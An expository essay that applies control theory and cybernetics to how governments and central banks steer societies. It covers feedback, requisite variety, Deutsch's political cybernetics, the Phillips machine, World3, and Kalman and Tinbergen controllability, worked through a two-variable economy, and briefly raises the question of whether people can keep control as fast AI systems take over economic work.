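# Controllability, requisite variety and feedback in the steering of societies

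## What it means to steer a society

Steering a society means deliberately moving it towards a goal and keeping it there despite disturbances from wars, harvests, inventions and its own members. Governments steer with laws, taxes and budgets, and central banks steer with interest rates. Voters try to steer governments. Two fields study steering in general. Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, works out which inputs make a system behave as desired. Cybernetics, a looser field named in the 1940s, studies control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Both fields provide tests of whether a given steerer can steer a given system, though some of these tests apply to societies more easily than others.

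### The feedback loop

A householder sets a thermostat to 20 °C. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, turns the heater on when the reading falls below 20, and turns it off when the room is warm enough. The householder is the *steerer*, the person, body or public that tries to move a system towards its goals. The *input* is the quantity that she, or the thermostat acting for her, sets, which here is the heater's power. The *output* is the quantity she can measure, which here is the thermometer reading. A *disturbance* is an influence on the system that she does not set, such as an open window or a cold night. *Feedback* means choosing inputs based on measured outputs. Without it, she would have to predict how many hours of heating a January day needs, and any error in her prediction would leave the room too hot or too cold.

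A system's *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the system develops. Air temperature alone is not the state of a room, because walls and radiators hold heat, and two rooms that both read 20 °C can be at different temperatures an hour later. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) gives the example of a stick balanced on a palm, whose state consists of a position and a velocity. A photograph shows how far the stick leans but not how fast it is falling, and the person balancing it needs to know both.

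The last term is *delay*, the time from an event to the first effect of the response to it. For example, a gust cools a room by three degrees, and the room keeps its temperature unless something heats or cools it. A unit that can do both, and that corrects the whole error each hour, returns the room to its target after one hour. If the readings reach the unit an hour late, the room stays three degrees cold for an hour, reaches the target at the second hour, and is three degrees too hot by the third, because the unit is still acting on an old reading. The room then swings between three degrees hot and three degrees cold, completing a cycle every six hours, and never settles. With the same delay, a unit that corrects only half of each error overshoots by three quarters of a degree and the swing dies away. Engineers call the size of the correction for a given error the *gain*. A gain that works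 perfectly without delay can keep the room from settling when readings arrive late. Overshoot has other causes too. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* describes a car whose speed control keeps a running total of past error. If a hill holds the car below its set speed of 60, the control may make up the loss by running at 80 down the other side.

The same loop describes a central bank that targets inflation. The bank is the steerer, its interest rate is the input, and the output is a price index, which statisticians publish some weeks after the prices it records. An oil shock or a failed harvest is a disturbance. The state includes wages, debts, unsold goods and people's expectations of next year's prices, and nobody measures all of it. A higher rate affects mortgages and business loans first, then spending, then prices, and the full effect commonly takes a year or more. A bank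 that reacted only to the latest figure would risk behaving like the heater with old readings, so central banks steer by forecasts. Unlike a heated room, firms and households respond to the bank's announcements before the rate has had any effect, and forecasting does not remove this difference.

### Bits and variety

Steerers differ in how many distinct actions they can take, and this number can be expressed in bits. A *bit* is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails. Two bits settle a choice among four such options, three bits among eight, and log₂ *n* bits among *n*. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) extended this arithmetic to possibilities in general. He defined the *variety* of a set as either the number of its distinct elements or the base-2 logarithm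 of that number, with the context showing which (reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Variety*).

A heater with an on/off switch has a variety of two, or one bit. A central bank that can leave its rate alone or move it up or down by a quarter, a half or three quarters of a point has seven options, or about 2.8 bits. If its committee meets eight times a year, it can choose among 7⁸ sequences of moves, nearly 5.8 million, or about 22.5 bits. If the country is divided into ten regions, each either booming or slumping, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, or 10 bits, at any one meeting. The bank has 2.8 bits with which to respond, and its single rate cannot cool one region while it warms another. Ashby's law of requisite variety is about this comparison. The count depends on how finely the distinctions are drawn. Using three conditions per region instead of two would raise the 1,024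 patterns to 59,049 without any change in the country.

### Two traditions

The engineering tradition starts with a device. Liu and Barabási trace the centrifugal governor to seventeenth-century windmills, where it regulated the gap and pressure between the millstones; James Watt later fitted one to the steam engine. Two balls spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage lets in less steam, so the engine slows. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave the first definitive mathematical account of it. The next step that matters here came about 1960, when Rudolf Kalman brought the idea of state into control theory, on the model of the phase space that physicists had used since the late nineteenth century. In its simplest, linear form the theory has two lines:

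x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the list of state quantities, x′ is their rate of change, u is the list of inputs, and y is the list of outputs. A, B and C are tables of numbers. A shows which quantities act on which others and how strongly, B shows where the inputs enter, and C shows which quantities the steerer can measure. Engineers add a term for disturbances when they need one. They can calculate a good deal about a system from these tables alone, including, by Kalman's test, whether its goals are within reach.

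This approach requires someone to fill in the tables. Liu and Barabási list three requirements: an accurate map of what is connected to what, a description of how the connected parts affect each other, and the values of the parameters. They report that at least one is missing for most complex systems, such as cells and communication networks, even though scientists can run experiments on both. They argue that one can answer many basic control questions without the full equations, but any A that someone writes down for a country is a rough approximation.

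Cybernetics grew from the same root. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published the book *Cybernetics* in 1948 and made the word from the Greek for steersman. Porcino (2025), in *Cybernetics*, quotes Wiener's explanation that he wanted to honour Maxwell's article on governors, since "governor" is a Latin corruption of the same Greek word. The new field stood out for its range. Ashby wrote for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists, assumed only elementary algebra, and set out principles for systems, such as a brain or a society, that are so large and complex that one can treat them only statistically. *Feedback thought at the intersection of systems and design science* reports that the system dynamics scholar George Richardson similarly divided the history in 1991 into a cybernetics thread and a servomechanisms thread. A servomechanism is a feedback device that moves a load to a commanded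 position.

Karl Deutsch was a refugee from Prague who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener also worked. Merritt, Russett and Dahl (2001), in *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*, credit him with spelling out what cybernetics implied for politics. His book *The Nerves of Government* (1963) treats government as a communication system. According to its preface, in the version on Politika Peru's *The nerves of government*, other writers had studied the bones and muscles of the body politic, meaning its laws and power, while this book was about its nerves. According to Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, Deutsch took the self-correcting loop from Wiener and the idea of measurable information from the mathematician Claude Shannon. In Deutsch's resulting diagram of the state, receiving organs take in information about the world and filter it. A decision centre compares what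 is left with stored memories of past actions, orders go out, and their results come back in through the receiving organs.

Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, quotes the working part of Deutsch's theory at length. A government pursuing a goal needs a stream of information about where the goal is, how far away it remains, and what the government's own last steps actually did, rather than what they were meant to do. Its chances of success depend on four quantities. *Load* is how far and how fast the target moves. *Lag* is the delay in responding, which Deutsch counted from the arrival of the information rather than from the event. *Gain* is the actual change in behaviour that each corrective step produces. *Lead* is how far ahead the government can accurately predict the target's position. More load or lag always lowers the chances of success, and more lead always raises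 them. More gain helps up to a point but can then do harm, as with the badly tuned heater. Deutsch's sources of lag included broad consultation and the time citizens need to change their habits after an order.

I think most readers would agree that Deutsch's theory has aged well as a way of asking questions about governments, but it never quite became a way of measuring them. Deutsch saw the need for numbers and set up the Yale Political Data Program to collect them. But when Powell tried to turn his chapters into a model of the United States Congress, she produced a loop diagram and a list of several dozen parameters, from "death of memory" to "propensity to innovate", without giving any of them a value. Seibel finds another reason why the programme stalled in the 1970s after an enthusiastic reception. A feedback loop needs a target, which the theory had no way to supply, and most of the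 designs that followed Deutsch's failed because society did not agree on where to set targets for "happiness" or "prosperity", or even on how to define them.

### The question and the order of the tests

People can keep control of a machine that makes fast adjustments for them, as Watt's customers did when a governor regulated the speed of their steam engines. A householder keeps control of a heater that switches itself on because she can read the thermometer, turn the dial and pull the plug, and because the room changes slowly enough for her to do so in time. For a society, the question is whether these conditions still hold well enough for people to keep control as systems that act faster than human decisions run more of the economy and public administration. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt it in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and expect AI labour to be "far too fast, large and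 complex for humans to oversee".

The tests give a way to take that doubt apart. Once it is clear who is steering what, and with which inputs, they run in this order:

1. Find out whether the goals can be reached and held at all; a system is *controllable* if some choice of inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time.
2. Find the points in the network of people, firms and offices where an input has to act in order to move the rest.
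3. Measure the effort by the *control energy*, the sum over time of the squared inputs needed to reach a state, since a goal can be within reach at a price that nobody will pay.
4. Check whether the system is *observable*, meaning that the steerer can work out its state from the outputs over time, and how far its *legibility* (the extent to which a state has arranged society so that its officials can measure it) helps or distorts the view.
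5. Compare the variety of the steerer's responses with the variety of the disturbances.
6. Estimate how many bits votes, prices and reports carry to the steerer, and how often.
7. Measure the *control bandwidth* of a human operator, the fastest rate of change that he or she can still correct.
8. Compare the delay of institutions, which is much longer than that of one operator, with the speed of the events they respond to.
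9. Check for *reflexivity*, the tendency of people to change their behaviour because of what others say, predict or do about them.

All nine then apply to *AI agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

No standard procedure or formula combines these tests, which come from different fields and give results in different units. Controllability is a yes or no, variety is measured in bits, and institutional delay is measured in months. The order of the tests follows engineering practice. Liu and Barabási, for instance, take controllability before observability, because one should know that control is possible before deciding how to exercise it. This order saves work when an early test fails, but passing one test does not make up for failing another, so a ministry with superb statistics and a three-year delay still acts too late.

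The tests also don't measure whether the goals are good. A police state that watches every citizen, can punish each one differently and consults nobody can steer well by these tests, because it has high observability, a wide range of responses and a short delay. Deutsch would have disputed how long this can last. According to Katzenstein's summary in *Karl Deutsch* (2014), he saw power as the inability or unwillingness to learn, the privilege of talking instead of listening, and thought that too much of it could dull a government's sense of its surroundings. He suggested that one could write the history of revolutions as a history of how badly informed the fallen governments were about their own countries. His argument concerns how long tyranny lasts, and some tyrannies have lasted for decades.

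The only norm Seibel can draw from political cybernetics is that a system should preserve and extend its capacity to learn, and he thinks this misses what political ethics is about. Katzenstein, who admired Deutsch, found that the approach evoked technocracy, with a captain on the bridge of the ship of state. That image doesn't show who chose the captain or whether the passengers can change the course. A government that can easily steer its public would score well on the nine tests, as would a public that can easily steer its government, so a score means little unless we know who is steering whom.

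## Describe who steers, what is steered and by what means

Whether something counts as an input or a disturbance depends on who is steering. The government budget is an input for a finance ministry but a disturbance for an independent central bank, which has to cope with a budget that ministers set. Before running the tests, an analyst therefore has to settle whose goals count, which quantities make up the state, which inputs the steerer controls, what the steerer measures, and what time period applies.

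The choice of time horizon affects the other choices. A central bank plans two or three years ahead, and population hardly changes in that time, so the bank can treat it as a constant. Someone planning pensions over fifty years should include it among the state variables.

### Whose goals

Nobody gives a society its goals in the way a householder gives them to a heating engineer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the choice of goals in control, which it defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, any of which would do. The definition excludes travelling faster than light, which is unattainable, winning the lottery without cheating, which nobody can do reliably, and making the sun rise, which will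 happen anyway.

They call whoever sets the goal the *entity* (here, the steerer) and the means of achieving it the *system*. Engineers use "system" for the thing steered, and that is its meaning below. The steerer can also be part of the means. The United States government, for example, set the goal of a moon landing and then helped achieve it, along with companies and up to 400,000 workers.

Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control:

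1. The entity can set goals, and can reset them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
2. It has a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
3. It has requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter the disturbances it meets. Only capacity that it will actually use counts, so a heater that could cope with a blizzard but never runs above half power may fall short.
4. The goals of its parts agree well enough with its own, as when a delivery company's drivers also want the parcels to arrive on time.

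Variety and agreement often conflict. Strict rules make a company's drivers act consistently, but also keep them from improvising when a road closes.

Kalman's controllability covers all states at once, whereas Chin and colleagues judge control goal by goal. On their account, a government that can hold inflation near 2 per cent but cannot raise the birth rate controls the first and not the second. This is closer to how people talk about governments. Its weakness is that whoever sets the goals also decides what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so a government can qualify as in control by limiting its goals to what a small intervention will achieve.

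Some theorists deny that anyone can control a society. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who think that social systems reproduce themselves by their own logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. Watson and Brezovec instead recommend "attunement", which means watching how a system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control, since a company also steers its drivers mostly through constraints and incentives. I think they're right that much of the dispute is about words, but it also affects how we describe what is steered. A central bank sets an interest rate but doesn't set anyone's spending, so it is a mistake to list spending as an input.

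Humanity as a whole is the hardest case. Chin and colleagues say it has "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. But they credit it with at least one loop that worked. Scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed by treaty to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has been recovering. The treaty gave that one goal a steerer, but most large questions about the human future have none, even if a description names "humanity" as the steerer.

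### Phillips's machine

In 1949 Bill Phillips, a New Zealand electrical engineer who had turned to economics in London, built a model of a national economy from transparent tanks and pipes with the economist Walter Newlyn. They assembled the prototype in a garage in Croydon with a £100 advance and air force surplus pumps (Bissell 2007, *The Moniac*). Coloured water stood for money. National income flowed in at the top, side channels drew off taxes and savings, and the rest was consumption.

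The water in the tanks represented stocks of money. A tank adds up the difference between inflow and outflow over time, so the water levels were the state. The inputs were the settings that an operator could change, including the government's taxing and spending. Pens driven by the water levels plotted outputs such as interest rates and imports. The machine simulated several years of economic activity in a few minutes and was accurate to about 4 per cent. Operators could draw a relationship as a curve even if nobody could write it as a formula.

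Phillips started from a very small model, a market with a stock of goods. Let p be the price, measured from its resting level. Producers supply l × p, consumers buy m × p, and the stock is n × p. Both m and n are negative, since people buy less when the price is high and the price is high when stocks are low. If consumers suddenly buy an extra amount Δv, then

n × (rate of change of p) = (l − m) × p − Δv

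and the price rises towards Δv/(l − m), quickly at first and then more slowly. With l = 0.5, m = −0.5 and n = −2, one extra unit of buying eventually raises the price by 1, and by 0.63 after two units of time. The state is a single number, because the price also fixes the stock. The extra buying is a disturbance. There is no input, so the equation describes a market that nobody is steering, and the full machine added a government that could.

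The machine also shows that a modeller chooses where the system ends. Ryder and Cavana (2021), in *A System Dynamics Translation of the Phillips Machine*, note that it displayed the difference between *exogenous* variables, which come from outside the model, and *endogenous* ones, which the model calculates. Foreign demand is exogenous on a single machine. Bissell mentions a machine built as a mirror image so that users could join two economies. Each country's demand for imports then became the other's exports, so foreign demand, previously an outside disturbance, became endogenous.

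Liberty Street Economics (2012), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that the full machine has no prices except interest rates, and so no inflation. A steerer whose goal is stable prices therefore can't use it. The omission matters much less for teaching students how saving and investment come to match, which is what the machine did best. The encyclopedia article *MONIAC Computer* quotes a broader objection by the economist Kate Raworth, who says that Phillips left out the economy's use of energy, although his own machine could not start until he switched on the electric pump.

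### The world models

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had begun his career on servomechanisms, tried the same thing for the whole planet. Hayes (2012) recounts in *Computation and the Human Predicament* that Forrester sketched his model on the flight home from a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and businessmen. Its five main quantities, as listed in Reason's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, were population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution and the fraction of capital that goes to agriculture.

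His former student Dennis Meadows led a team that enlarged the model into World3, the basis of *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), which sold 10 million copies. The book concluded that if the growth trends of the time continued, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity.

World3 has about 150 equations, but only 12 of them calculate levels, the equivalent of Phillips's tanks. The model's state consists of those levels plus whatever is still passing through its built-in delays. The other equations calculate flows or pass information from one part of the model to another. The simulation runs from 1900 to 2100.

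The inputs are harder to identify. The modellers intervened by changing a constant in a chosen year and running the simulation again. In one of Forrester's runs, better technology cuts the use of natural resources by 75 per cent in 1970 without lowering living standards, and the result is a pollution crisis. Such runs are useful because they show that a sensible measure can do harm elsewhere, but they don't identify who would make the change. When the World3 team tested a birth rate that fell to match the death rate, they set aside for the moment whether this was politically feasible. Meadows and colleagues described what would follow if "the world's people decide", but the world's people have no locus of authority.

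In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) wrote the World3 model in one line, in which the next values of its variables depend on their present values, some outside variables and a set of fixed parameters. He reported that economists and engineers had convinced many people that technological change and markets, both missing from the model, could keep scarce resources from slowing growth much. When a metal runs short, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. In World3, the stock of resources can only fall.

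Hayes reports other critics' complaints that the modellers merged coal, iron and diamonds into one resource and pesticides and nuclear waste into one pollutant, and that global averages hide who goes hungry. The model also needs more than 400 constants and starting values, and the team did no statistical analysis of the errors in them. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how well the model suited its purpose.

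Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) rejected Nordhaus's earlier criticism in *The debate on World dynamics*, and the World3 team kept its conclusions through two later editions. Hayes mentions a comparison by Graham Turner that found a close match between the model and the data for 1970 to 2000. The match supports the model less than it seems to, because population and industry in the standard run grow until the end of the twentieth century and collapse afterwards. The comparison therefore mostly tested the growth, which few critics had disputed.

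Even the goal caused trouble, because no one can tell how far away a goal is until it has a unit. A 1992 sequel proposed a world whose people would be content with industrial output of $350 per person a year, and claimed that this could provide the material comforts of Europe. Nordhaus objected that this was closer to the living standards of Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus calculated that even on that basis the claim was wrong by a factor of 11.

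### A two-variable economy

The later tests use an example small enough to work through by hand. The steerer is a central bank, and its goal is to keep inflation on target without a boom or a slump. Time moves in steps of one quarter. The state consists of inflation and the *output gap*, which is the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than it can sustain. The only input is the interest rate.

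output gap next quarter = 0.8 × output gap − 0.5 × interest rate

inflation next quarter = inflation + 0.2 × output gap

All three quantities are deviations in percentage points. Inflation of 1 means one point above target, and an interest rate of 1 means one point above the *neutral* rate, which neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. The coefficients are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for any country.

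The 0.8 means that a boom or slump fades by a fifth each quarter if the bank does nothing. Inflation does not fade. A one-point boom adds 0.2 to inflation in the next quarter, then 0.16, then 0.128, and the additions sum to a full point that stays until the bank removes it. The interest rate does not appear in the second line, so the bank can affect inflation only by way of the output gap. Suppose that everything is on target and the bank raises its rate by one point for a single quarter:

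| Quarter | Interest rate | Output gap | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| Much later | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Inflation does not start to fall until the second quarter, and after a year it has fallen only about half as far as it eventually will. Phillips later studied how such lags affect economic policy.

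In the notation of control theory, x is the pair (output gap, inflation), u is the interest rate, and the next x is Ax + Bu. The rows of A are (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 1), and B is (−0.5, 0). A disturbance adds a term to one or both equations. The model leaves out households, debts, the exchange rate and the government.

### When straight lines fail

In the equations, if the bank held its rate one point high forever, the output gap would settle at −2.5 and inflation would fall by half a point every quarter. The equations are *linear*, which means that doubling the cause always doubles the effect. Real relationships are not linear, so no real economy would behave this way.

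*Linearisation* replaces each curved relationship with its tangent at a chosen state, the *operating point*, and the tangent is nearly right close to that state. In the example, the operating point is an economy with no output gap, inflation on target and a neutral interest rate. Each number in A and B is a slope at that point, which is how much next quarter's value of one quantity changes when another changes slightly and the rest stay the same.

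Suppose the true quarterly change in inflation is e^(0.2 × gap) − 1, a curve steeper in booms than in slumps. Its slope at a gap of zero is 0.2, the same as the straight line in the example. For a gap of half a point, the curve gives 0.105 and the line gives 0.1, which is almost the same. For a boom of five points, the curve gives 1.72 and the line gives 1. In a slump of five points, inflation falls by 0.63 on the curve and by 1 on the line, so a bank that relied on the line would overestimate how much a deep recession lowers inflation. The bank can correct this by recalculating the slope as the economy moves, as engineers routinely do.

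Recalculating the slopes doesn't help at a *threshold*, a point where the behaviour changes abruptly. A central bank cannot push its interest rate far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. If the neutral rate is 2 per cent, the interest rate in the example, measured relative to it, cannot go much below −2. With an output gap of −6, closing the gap in one quarter would take a rate of −9.6 under the equations. At −2 the gap is still −3.8 a quarter later. World3 also has thresholds. Hayes found that its formula for life expectancy keeps the result between 20 and 80 years, and that the table for the effect of health services switches to another in 1940, so slopes calculated for 1939 would not apply in 1941.

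A missing variable causes errors in prediction even close to the operating point. If two countries have the same output gap, inflation and interest rate, but households in one owe far more on their mortgages, the same rise in rates will cut spending more there. The output gap and inflation therefore don't describe the whole state, just as air temperature didn't for the heated room. One way to check for a missing variable is to find quarters that started with the same figures and the same policy, and see whether they later differed by more than ordinary shocks can explain.

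The parameters can also change while the list of variables stays right. Suppose most households move to fixed-rate mortgages and the 0.5 in the first line falls to 0.25. A bank still assuming 0.5 would respond to a one-point boom by raising its rate by 1.6 points, expecting the gap to close in one quarter because 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.6 is zero. Instead the gap would be 0.4. The bank can correct this by re-estimating the parameter, provided the parameter changes more slowly than the statistics arrive. Re-estimation is less reliable when the policy itself changes the parameter, as when people learn how the bank behaves and act in advance.

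## Test whether the goals can be reached and held

The bank in the two-variable economy has two goals but only one interest rate to pursue them with. Kalman's test uses the tables A and B to determine whether any sequence of rates could achieve both.

### Kalman's rank condition

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman traced the idea of controllability to a controller that engineers discussed in the 1950s, which reduces an error to exactly zero after a few steps.

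Suppose the example economy is on target. The bank sets its rate at u₀ this quarter and at u₁ next quarter. The first setting moves the state to B × u₀. Over the following quarter the economy carries that effect forward, which in the equations means multiplying it by A, and the second setting adds its own effect. After two quarters the state is

AB × u₀ + B × u₁

B is the effect of a one-point rise after one quarter, and AB is its effect after two. Since the bank chooses u₀ and u₁ freely, it can reach exactly the states that are combinations of these two columns. These combinations cover every pair of output gap and inflation unless the columns lie along one line, in which case the bank can only move the economy along that line.

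For a system with n state quantities, the test is to write B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side and find the *rank* of this matrix, which is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. If the rank is n, the steerer can reach any state. With a single input, n columns are enough, because Kalman proved that once one column is a mixture of the earlier ones, so is every later column. Taking more than n steps therefore doesn't let the steerer push the system in any new direction.

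In the example, B is (−0.5, 0) and AB is (−0.4, −0.1), the entries for quarters 1 and 2 in the earlier table of a one-quarter rate rise. Their determinant is (−0.5) × (−0.1) − (−0.4) × 0 = 0.05. Because it is not zero, the two columns are independent, and a single interest rate can bring the economy to any combination of output gap and inflation in two quarters. The entry for quarter 3, (−0.32, −0.18), equals 1.8 × AB − 0.8 × B, so it is not another independent column.

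The bank can also calculate the settings it needs. Only the first setting has time to affect inflation, so to reach inflation p and output gap g the bank needs u₀ = −10p and then u₁ = 8p − 2g. Cutting inflation by one point and ending with no output gap takes a rate ten points above neutral for one quarter and eight points below it for the next. No real bank would do this, but the rank condition puts no limit on the size of the inputs.

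If the government replaces the interest rate with a price control that lowers inflation by half a point and does nothing else, B becomes (0, −0.5). AB is the same, because inflation doesn't affect output in these equations. The determinant is therefore zero, and the government can't affect the output gap however often it changes the control.

Kalman proved something else that matters for policy. If a steerer wants to bring every starting state to the target in the fewest steps, the input has to follow one particular rule based on the current state. In the example the rule is

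interest rate = 3.6 × output gap + 10 × inflation

He had not assumed feedback at the outset. It followed from the requirement.

### Reaching and holding

To hold a state, the bank has to keep it the same from one quarter to the next. In the example's second equation, inflation changes by 0.2 × output gap each quarter, so it stays constant only when the gap is zero. The bank can therefore hold inflation at any rate, but only with a zero output gap and a neutral interest rate.

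The bank can reach a one-point boom with inflation on target, but it can hold the two together for only one quarter. It gets there by leaving the rate alone for a quarter and then cutting it by two points. One quarter later, inflation is 0.2 points above target whatever the bank does. If the bank prolongs the boom by keeping the rate 0.4 points below neutral, inflation rises by 0.2 points every quarter and is 0.8 points higher after a year.

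Where a state can be held in principle, disturbances will still knock the economy away from it. Among the main results that Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, lists is a theorem linking the two abilities: a linear system is completely controllable if and only if feedback from its state can make deviations die away at any rates the designer chooses. For example, the rule

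interest rate = 1.4 × output gap + 2 × inflation

makes one part of any deviation shrink by half each quarter and the rest by 40 per cent. Starting from inflation one point too high, the bank raises its rate by two points, and a year later inflation is 0.4 above target. Every new shock fades in the same way. Holding a goal in practice means staying near it like this, since a shock to prices has always done some damage before the rate can affect them.

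### Tinbergen's rule

Economists had a simpler test before Kalman's. In the early 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen asked when a government could hit several fixed targets at once. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, call his answer the golden rule. It says that a policymaker can reach its targets if it has as many independent instruments (what this reference calls inputs) as independent targets.

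A government with two taxes can hit targets for both output and imports if the taxes affect them in different proportions, because it can then solve two equations for the two tax rates. If both taxes cut output and imports in the same proportions, they are equivalent to a single tax, and the government will hit both targets only by luck.

A government with too few policy instruments has to compromise between its goals. Henri Theil, another Dutch economist, proposed that it should choose the settings that minimise a *loss function*, a formula that weights the miss on each goal and adds them up. This always produces a policy, but someone has to supply the weights. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wanted to find them by interviewing policymakers.

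The example bank has two targets and one instrument, so it fails Tinbergen's rule, yet it passes Kalman's test. Tinbergen's rule concerns the values an economy can settle at, while Kalman's test concerns the values it can pass through. For this reason, the critic John Culbertson doubted that Tinbergen's framework had any clear application to economies that are still changing.

Preston (1972), in *Controllability and Optimality in Economic Stabilisation Theory*, split the problem of stabilising an economy in two. The government first picks a resting point that its instruments can sustain, which is Tinbergen's problem, and then looks for a path to it, which is Kalman's. If there are as many independent instruments as state quantities, the path always exists, because the columns of B cover every direction. With fewer instruments, a path is guaranteed only if A carries their effects into the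 directions that B misses.

Preston worked out when one instrument is enough to steer an economy whose natural patterns of change fade or grow at different rates. A natural pattern (an *eigenvector*) is a combination of quantities that keeps its proportions as it fades or grows. One instrument is enough if its immediate effect includes some of every pattern. The price control fails this condition because it directly changes only inflation, and a change in inflation alone is itself one of the patterns, so it never spreads to other quantities.

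Failing the test matters less when disturbances in the unreachable part of an economy die out by themselves, because policymakers can wait. But Preston pointed out that impatience with how slowly the economy adjusts by itself is a main reason for having a stabilisation policy. If the disturbances grow, waiting makes things worse. Preston also suggested that some stubborn economic problems may arise because the economy's structure insulates part of it from every available instrument. Better statistics or more expert officials would not solve those problems.

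A government may want inflation to follow an announced path, say 5, 4, 3 and then 2 per cent, as well as to settle at a resting point. Economists call this *path controllability*, and Masanao Aoki generalised Tinbergen's rule to it in 1975 with a rank condition. Wohltmann (1984), in *A Note on Aoki's Conditions for Path Controllability*, found that in continuous time Aoki's condition is necessary, but is sufficient only if the steerer can use impulses, infinitely strong pushes that last an instant, which no tax or interest rate can provide. Wohltmann also showed that if the targets are the state quantities themselves, path controllability is equivalent to Tinbergen's condition. So one instrument may be enough to reach any state, but keeping every quantity on a chosen path takes one independent instrument for each. The example bank can put inflation on any path from the second quarter onwards,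 provided it accepts whatever output gap results.

Buiter and Gersovitz (1981), in *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy*, argued that the conditions for any kind of dynamic controllability are weaker than Tinbergen's, and that reaching a state can matter even if the government can't maintain it. For example, a country may have to meet limits on inflation and debt on a certain date to join a currency union. People need employment and clean air every year, so those goals call for the stricter test of whether the government can maintain them.

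With too few instruments, a policymaker can reach some combinations of targets but not others. In *Target Controllability and Time Consistency*, Yuan and Miller (2013) studied a central bank in an economy where inflation depends partly on its own past and partly on what people expect. They proved that the bank can bring inflation and output to their target values in the long run if and only if those values satisfy the economy's long-run *Phillips curve*, which relates inflation to output. This holds whether the bank commits itself in advance or decides afresh each quarter. In the example economy, the corresponding condition is a zero output gap. Yuan and Miller trace the constant part of persistent excess inflation to giving a bank with only one instrument an output target that the economy cannot sustain, whereas economists often blame central banks' temptation to break their promises.

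### When the effect of an instrument is uncertain

Tinbergen's rule and its dynamic versions assume that the policymaker knows what each instrument does. In 1967 the American economist William Brainard asked what a policymaker should do without that knowledge. A bank that knows the 0.5 in the example exactly responds to a one-point boom with the 1.6-point rise worked out earlier.

Suppose instead that the effect is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Raising the rate by u then gives an expected squared miss of

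(0.8 − 0.5u)² + 0.0625u²

The first term comes from the average gap that remains, and the second from the extra variation the bank creates by acting. Their sum is smallest at u = 1.28, so the bank should do 80 per cent of what it would do under certainty and expect to leave a gap of 0.16. Its expected squared miss is then 0.128, compared with 0.16 if it acts at full strength.

Uncertainty about the instruments also gives a steerer a reason to use more of them than there are targets, and to use all of them gently. Suppose the bank has a second instrument with the same average effect and the same standard deviation, and the two errors are unrelated. Under Tinbergen's rule the second instrument is redundant, because there is only one target. But if the bank moves each instrument by about 0.71, the errors partly cancel and the expected squared miss falls to 0.071.

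Brainard's case for caution applies when a central bank is unsure how strongly its own actions will work. A larger move then adds risk, because the uncertainty about its effect grows with its size. Uncertainty about shocks that arrive regardless of what the bank does, such as a bad harvest, gives it no reason to hold back.

### Several steerers

Most societies have many steerers with overlapping goals. Acocella and colleagues treat policy as a game and apply Tinbergen's rule to each steerer separately. A *Nash equilibrium* of such a game is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

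Suppose a government and a central bank both act on the example economy. One unit of public spending raises the output gap by one point, and one point on the interest rate lowers it by half a point. The bank's only target is a gap of zero. The government wants a one-point boom but also wants to limit its spending, so it has two targets and one instrument. Whatever the government spends, the bank sets its rate at twice that amount and the gap stays at zero. This illustrates Acocella and colleagues' first result, that if one player has enough instruments for its targets, other players cannot move a target they share with it to a different value. The government's spending raises interest rates but does not change the gap.

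If the government cares only about the boom, it too has enough instruments, and the two goals conflict. The government spends one unit, the bank raises its rate by two points, the government spends another unit, and so on. No pair of settings satisfies both, so the game has no equilibrium. If both want the same gap, countless combinations of spending and interest rates would produce it, and they must find a way to agree on one.

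In *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets*, Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett (2005) extended both results to games played over time. They also found that, in a widely used model of monetary policy, small changes in the policy rule or in how people form expectations can make an equilibrium appear or disappear. That is a reason to be careful with conclusions about actual governments.

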